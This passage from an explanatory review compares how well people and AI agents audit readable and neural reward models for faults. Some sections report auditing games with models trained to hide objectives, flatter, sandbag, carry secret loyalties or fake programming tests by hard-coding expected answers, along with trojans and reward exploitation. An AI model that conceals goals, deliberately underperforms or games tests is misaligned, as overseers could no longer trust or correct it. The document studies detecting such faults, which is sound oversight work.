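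Suppose a gloomy review scores 0.10, a cheerful rewrite scores 0.16, and a gloomy rewrite of that rewrite scores 0.13. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.06 for sentiment. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.03, because both are tidier than the original, so tidiness no longer adds to the difference. The method assumes that rewriting makes similar unwanted changes in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to that of sentiment. Researchers could use it to check that each of ArmoRM's heads responds to its own quality and not to others.

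*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes a reward with fixed weights, computed as the average of five named scores, so each score has a weight of one-fifth. These weights are easy to read, but they don't show whether each score measures what it is named for.

### Why reading weights cannot expose a wrong name

Suppose a model has a weight of 0.5 on a component called safety. If the component measures safety, s, and nothing else, its contribution to the reward is

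0.5 × s.

If the component also responds to length, ℓ, its score might be 0.8s + 0.6ℓ, and its contribution would be

0.5 × (0.8s + 0.6ℓ) = 0.4s + 0.3ℓ.

The list reads "safety: 0.5" in both cases. The weight has a sensible sign and size, so it would also pass a sign constraint. The list omits the information that distinguishes the models, so even a skilled reviewer could not tell them apart by reading the weights.

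A reviewer could tell the models apart by adding harmless padding to an answer, which would raise one model's score and leave the other's unchanged. This requires access to the model and time for each component. Testing 89 components on 20 pairs of responses each would require judging 1,780 pairs. Gaebler and colleagues gave much of this work to AI systems. GPT-5.4-mini graded the same responses repeatedly, and AI editors looked for inconsistent or mistaken grades and reworded the items. Such checks can catch unclear wording, but an editor that misinterprets a term in the same way as the grader might miss the error.

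### Inspecting one's own model

The researchers in these studies had several advantages over an outside reviewer. They knew how the training data was produced, which is why Kalra and Brown could expect a fault in the cart's reward. They knew what each component was supposed to measure, and they could examine a suspicious one for as long as they liked. They could also choose which examples to publish, and faults they missed do not appear in their papers.

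A reviewer who does not know whether a fault exists has to judge every weight, while one who already suspects sycophancy needs to check only one. Suppose the first reviewer checks 89 weights, one of them faulty, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That would produce an average of 88 × 0.05 = 4.4 false alarms, so even if the reviewer always caught the faulty weight, fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

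None of these studies included reviewers in that position, so they provide no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Gaebler and colleagues have released their rubric and fitted weights, so another team could run such a test by showing Gemma's list and GPT-OSS's list to people who have not read the paper and counting how many flag sycophancy in each.

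## How reviewers perform when they audit neural reward models

Readable weights could be worth having even if reviewers miss many of the faults in them, because the same people might miss more in a neural reward model. Checking this requires counting how often people find faults in neural models, which researchers have done for language models and image classifiers but apparently not for reward models. In most research on neural reward models, researchers apply a new method and report the faults they found with it.

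### Teams that searched for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of the four teams found the planted objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes how Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Another was that they penalise a certain kind of variable in the programming language Kotlin. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences.

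The teams therefore audited a trained language model, not a reward model. Because the beliefs were false, inspecting a real reward model would not have revealed them. Auditors can also talk to a language model, whereas most reward models only output a number. In one technique from the same experiment, auditors have the model write the user's next message, which can reveal information that it has learned to withhold when answering.

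Three successes out of four is impressive because the question was open-ended and a guess would almost certainly have been wrong. But with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The model they examined did have a planted objective, so the result can't be used to measure how often teams raise false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

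Human auditing games are hard to repeat because players who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in four different ways, producing 56 models. The agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

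| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and summaries of an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a version of the model altered to be more honest | 22.3% |

Extra information sometimes made the agent perform worse. The altered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

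The data scientists did something similar when they saw a strange spike at age 38 and found a reason to accept it. However, results from an AI agent are only weak evidence about people. The scoring was also generous, because nine wrong guesses carried no penalty.

### People who judged faulty image classifiers

Two experiments with image classifiers included networks that worked properly as well as faulty ones. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal-recognition software. They saw pictures of dogs, the breeds a network predicted, and heat maps showing which parts of each picture most affected the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

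The correctly trained network received median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the kind of heat map. A network trained on mislabelled pictures received 1 or 2, but participants rejected it mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about a network that had learned to rely on backgrounds instead of the animals. Most said that its heat maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but its median ratings were still 2 or 3, and some participants recommended it.

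A reviewer of reward scores would have fewer clues than these participants, because a wrong score doesn't look wrong by itself the way a wrong breed does.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues then tested whether it matters if people know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They told a random subset of their 200 participants about possible spurious cues. Such cues, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

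Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the network's predictions. The heat maps were the same kind as in the earlier study. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept someone has chosen to test, such as stripes. The third method lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale.

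| Explanation | Sound network, uninformed | Faulty network, uninformed | Sound network, informed | Faulty network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No uninformed group clearly rejected the faulty networks. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating by one point, but only to the middle of the scale. Among informed participants, only those with concept scores rejected a faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. They also rated the sound network a point lower than the uninformed group did, so the warning may have made people more suspicious in general. The ratings were also noisy, as informed people who saw only predictions gave the faulty network a higher median than the sound one.

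Adebayo and colleagues also calculated how closely each heat map matched the one expected from a network that relied only on the hospital tag, with 1 meaning the two were identical. For networks that estimated age from hand X-rays, the match was 0.65 to 0.81 when the network relied on the tag. When the X-ray contained a tag but the network did not rely on it, the match was still 0.46 to 0.61. A reviewer could therefore see the tag highlighted in both cases and wrongly flag the sound network. Blurred backgrounds, a cue that people can't easily see, were hard to detect with any of the methods.

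### Choosing the trigger from eight options

A trojan is a planted fault that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. One trojan in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) made a network label almost any picture with a smiley-face emoji as a bullfrog. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted 12 trojans and used nine tools to generate pictures that might reveal the triggers. Online workers looked at these pictures and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options.

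The competition paper reports that people using the best tool chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. None of the tools worked when the trigger was an artistic style applied to a picture. People still did better than an AI model that the researchers tried as a replacement.

The workers knew there was a trigger and had the right answer in front of them, so their task was easier than an open search. They also could not raise a false alarm, because they had to name a trigger, not judge whether one existed.

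### What a reward network looks at

Researchers have also applied heat maps to reward models, but without counting how often reviewers find faults. Michaud, Gleave and Russell describe *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) as the earliest such work. They trained neural networks to predict rewards in small grid tasks and Atari games where they knew the true reward.

In one task, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which could be in either of two corners. The network's input was two pictures of the grid, one before a move and one after. For each pixel, the researchers calculated how much a small change would alter the predicted reward, and plotted the results as a map.

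The map suggested that the network mostly ignored the first picture. This was odd, because the agent covers the block when it reaches the goal, so only the first picture shows where the block was. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 1 whenever it could see no goal block in the second picture. They tested this with pictures they had made by hand:

- With no goal block anywhere, the correct reward was 0, but the network output nearly 1.
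- With blocks in both corners and the agent on one of them, the correct reward was 1, but the network output nearly 0.

The guess was right, but the fault did less damage than a reviewer might expect. When the researchers trained policies in a version with two goals, the faulty reward worked almost as well as the true one. Standing on a goal earned about 0 and every other position earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. The same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made the goal blocks disappear, because the agent would head for that object.

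In the submarine game Seaquest, the heat map showed that the network was responding to the score display instead of the gameplay. Removing the display made the predicted rewards much noisier, but policies trained on them still scored 540, or 58% of the 934 that policies reached with the true reward. With the display, policies trained on the predicted rewards scored 712, or 41% of the 1,746 reached with the true reward.

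Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods can show what a reward network responds to but not how a fault will affect the policy. Reviewers who read weights face the same difficulty, because in both cases a large change in the reward can leave the ranking of behaviours unchanged. Adding a potential-based shaping term, for example, has this effect.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a way to search chatbot reward models for faults without first suspecting a particular one. They had ten models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Sorting the scores gave a complete ranking of one-token answers for each model.

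The words at the top of each list were mostly unsurprising, such as "love" in one model and "freedom" in another. Ordinary names for groups of people appeared near the bottom, among words for violence and fragments of computer code. In one model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, just below "jihadists". The researchers suspect that reward models learn to penalise these names because they often appear in the harmful examples that the models are trained to reject.

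They then compared the models' rankings with a human ranking from a website where more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked around 200th of more than 7,000 items on the website but averaged about 6,600th in the models. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the site's users were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, but a gap this large is strong evidence of a fault.

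The models also differed from one another. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged 0.29 between people and models and 0.55 between two models. If there are no ties, this means people and models ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, compared with about 78% for two models. The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones, even though a word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) investigates the suspicion that such quirks come from the language models on which developers build reward models.

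Scoring every answer guarantees that any wrongly scored word is in the list, but a person still has to notice it. Reviewers can easily see words at the extremes, but they can easily miss a word in the middle of the list that is ranked 20,000 places too low. The method also covers only very short answers, and a reward model might score a word differently in a full response. The researchers used a separate search algorithm to find a few longer answers with extreme scores.

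Other tests begin with a list of suspected faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked five strong reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still distorted their scores. They also found newer problems, such as a preference for the style of particular language models.

### Turning a neural reward model into a rubric

Reviewers could avoid reading a neural model at all if a program first translated it into words. OpenAI researchers took this approach in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their method, ARGO, starts with a reward model and a set of prompts with two responses each. It then repeats four steps:

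1. A language model writes several candidate rubrics.
2. A second language model, the judge, uses each rubric to compare the responses, and the program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write rubrics that match well.
4. The program rewrites the first model's instructions in light of what worked.

If the reward model prefers one response with probability p and the judge prefers it with probability q, the mismatch is

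D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

When p is 0.8, D is 0 if the judge also gives 0.8, 0.09 if it gives 0.6, and 0.33 if it gives 0.4 and so prefers the other response.

The researchers measured fidelity as the share of new pairs on which the judge and the reward model chose the same response. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, agreement was about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its rubric described concrete deliverables as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and listed a preference for accepting the user's premise as valid. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such a reward could encourage flattery and confident errors. In another test, a reward model for web pages preferred an attractive page with broken buttons, and its rubric gave usability a low priority.

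These are plausible faults that would be hard to see in a neural network's parameters. But 76% agreement means the rubric gives the wrong answer for about one pair in four, and a serious fault could be among those pairs. Even 95% agreement would not rule out a fault that affects 5% of pairs. The paper also doesn't report how often people find a fault by reading a rubric, and the researchers list the effect of editing a rubric on a policy as an open question.

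For a second reward model, trained on experts' preferences, rubrics from the middle of training had explicit weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for tone. Later rubrics matched the reward model better, but most of them dropped the weights and left the judge to decide how to combine the criteria, so a reviewer could not see from these how much each criterion counted.

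### Testing explanations by editing responses

A rubric can match a reward model's choices without giving the right reasons for them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the reasons one at a time. A language model reads two responses and suggests behaviours that might explain why one scored higher, such as breaking an answer into steps. For each behaviour, a second language model adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour should raise the first response's score, and removing it should lower the other's.

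Explanations written by GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Training other language models on the results of such tests raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. Some failures may come from edits that accidentally changed something else. Still, reviewers should not assume that a fluent explanation of a neural reward model's score is true.

The researchers used the explanations to identify six possible biases in one reward model, including padding, formal language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They retrained the model on examples in which the worse response had one of these features. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the biases. The main experiments did not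 measure whether the explanations helped people, and a language model judged the explanations' quality.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An auditor without access to a reward model can try to infer it from the language model it was used to train. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's responses before and after training. It represents each response as a list of numbers taken from a language model's internal activity, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that the reward favours the trained model's response over the original model's.

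The method starts with a wide range of possible weights and uses Bayes' rule to narrow it over five rounds of data. The output is a probability distribution over weights, which shows how uncertain the inferred reward is.

This lets an auditor distinguish a close decision from ignorance about the reward. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and one gives a response an 80% chance of being preferred while the other gives it 20%. The average is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each set has an uncertainty of 0.72 bits, so the remaining 0.28 bits come from not knowing which set is right. If both sets gave 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from ignorance about the weights.

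The researchers tested the method on models trained to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then trained new policies on the inferred rewards. When the reward was inferred from one round of data, the policy exploited it by producing broken, repetitive text that avoided toxic words. Rewards inferred from two or more rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did. However, a narrow distribution doesn't guarantee that the weights are right, because more data of the same kind can narrow it around the same mistake.

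The inferred reward has the same mathematical form as a structured reward model, but its components have no names, so a reviewer could print every weight and learn almost nothing. The researchers checked the reward by comparing it with the classifier and by training policies on it, so the experiments don't measure how well people audit.

### Contributions that add up but can mislead

Some tools do produce a readable list of contributions to a neural reward. The score of a typical reward model is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer, and those numbers are themselves the sum of what each earlier part of the network has added. The reward therefore splits exactly into one contribution per part:

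r = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where b is a constant. This looks much like a structured reward model, and a reader might take the largest contribution as the main cause of the score.

Nadaf tested this interpretation on ArmoRM and on the neural reward model Skywork. For pairs of responses, he calculated how much each of 64 parts of the network contributed to the difference in score. He then copied each part's activity while the network read the worse response into the network while it read the better one, and measured how much the score changed. If a part's contribution reflected its causal effect, ranking the parts by contribution should have given a similar order to ranking them by change in score.

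Parts with larger contributions did not tend to cause larger changes when replaced. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, a part in the last layer made the largest contribution (5.60), but replacing a part in the first layer caused the largest change (30.31).

For example, suppose part A adds 1 to the reward, and part B takes A's output as input and adds three times as much. The reward is 1 + 3 = 4, and the list of contributions makes B look three times as important as A. But removing A lowers the reward by 4, because B then has no input, while removing B lowers it by only 3. In a real network, later parts can also compensate for a missing one.

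The test used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities per model, so the exact correlations are unreliable. For ArmoRM, the contributions also relate to the average of its nineteen heads, not its final score. But even a few clear mismatches show that contributions can add up perfectly and still give a wrong idea of what a change would do.

Structured reward models have an advantage here. If a reward is 0.5 × safety + 0.3 × accuracy, setting the first weight to zero removes only the safety term from every score. But if a neural network calculates the safety score, the same uncertainty applies to that network.

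### Comparing these results with readable weights

The table puts the main counts for neural models beside those for readable rewards and predictors.

| What people examined | What they had to do | Success | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reward functions of four numbers each | Choose the better one | 65% | 50% |
| Curves or feature scores for an income model | Report faults planted in particular features | 25% | Very low |
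| Additive-model scores, after practice with the fault | Say whether the fault was present | 64% | About 50% |
| Language model with a hidden objective | Work out the objective | 3 of 4 teams | Very low |
| Pictures made to reveal a trojan | Choose the trigger from eight | 49% | 12.5% |

The raw percentages are a poor guide to which kind of model is easier to audit, partly because the number of options makes a large difference. Under the model of judgement used earlier for Hungry-Thirsty, the reinforcement learning experts' 65% with two options corresponds to a gap of 0.54 standard deviations between better and worse options. The online workers' 49% with eight options corresponds to a gap of about 1.3, so they separated right from wrong answers more clearly despite their lower percentage. But they were looking at pictures designed to resemble the answer, while the experts had to work out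 how an agent would behave over 200 steps.

The studies also differed in their reviewers, faults and effort. Each expert made twelve choices between small reward functions, while each auditing team investigated a single language model. Researchers had planted the hidden objective and the trojans, whereas most of the poor Hungry-Thirsty rewards were unintentional mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge naturally, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a model.

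Comparisons within a single study are safer, and for both kinds of model they show that people do better when they know what to look for. The warning helped in the apartment experiment. Knowing about possible cues helped with the image classifiers, but only in combination with concept scores.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given reviewers a structured and a neural reward model with the same fault and counted how many reviewers found it in each. Christian and colleagues included ArmoRM among their ten reward models, but ranked its final scores and did not examine its named heads or weights. Gaebler and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same sort of biased job recommendations, but measured how biased the resulting policies were.

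Kalra and Brown came closest to comparing how well reviewers audit readable and neural reward models. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole, their decision tree and neural network had the same fault, but before training an agent they could see it only in the tree. This favours the readable model, although the reviewers were Kalra and Brown themselves, who had built both models and already expected the fault.
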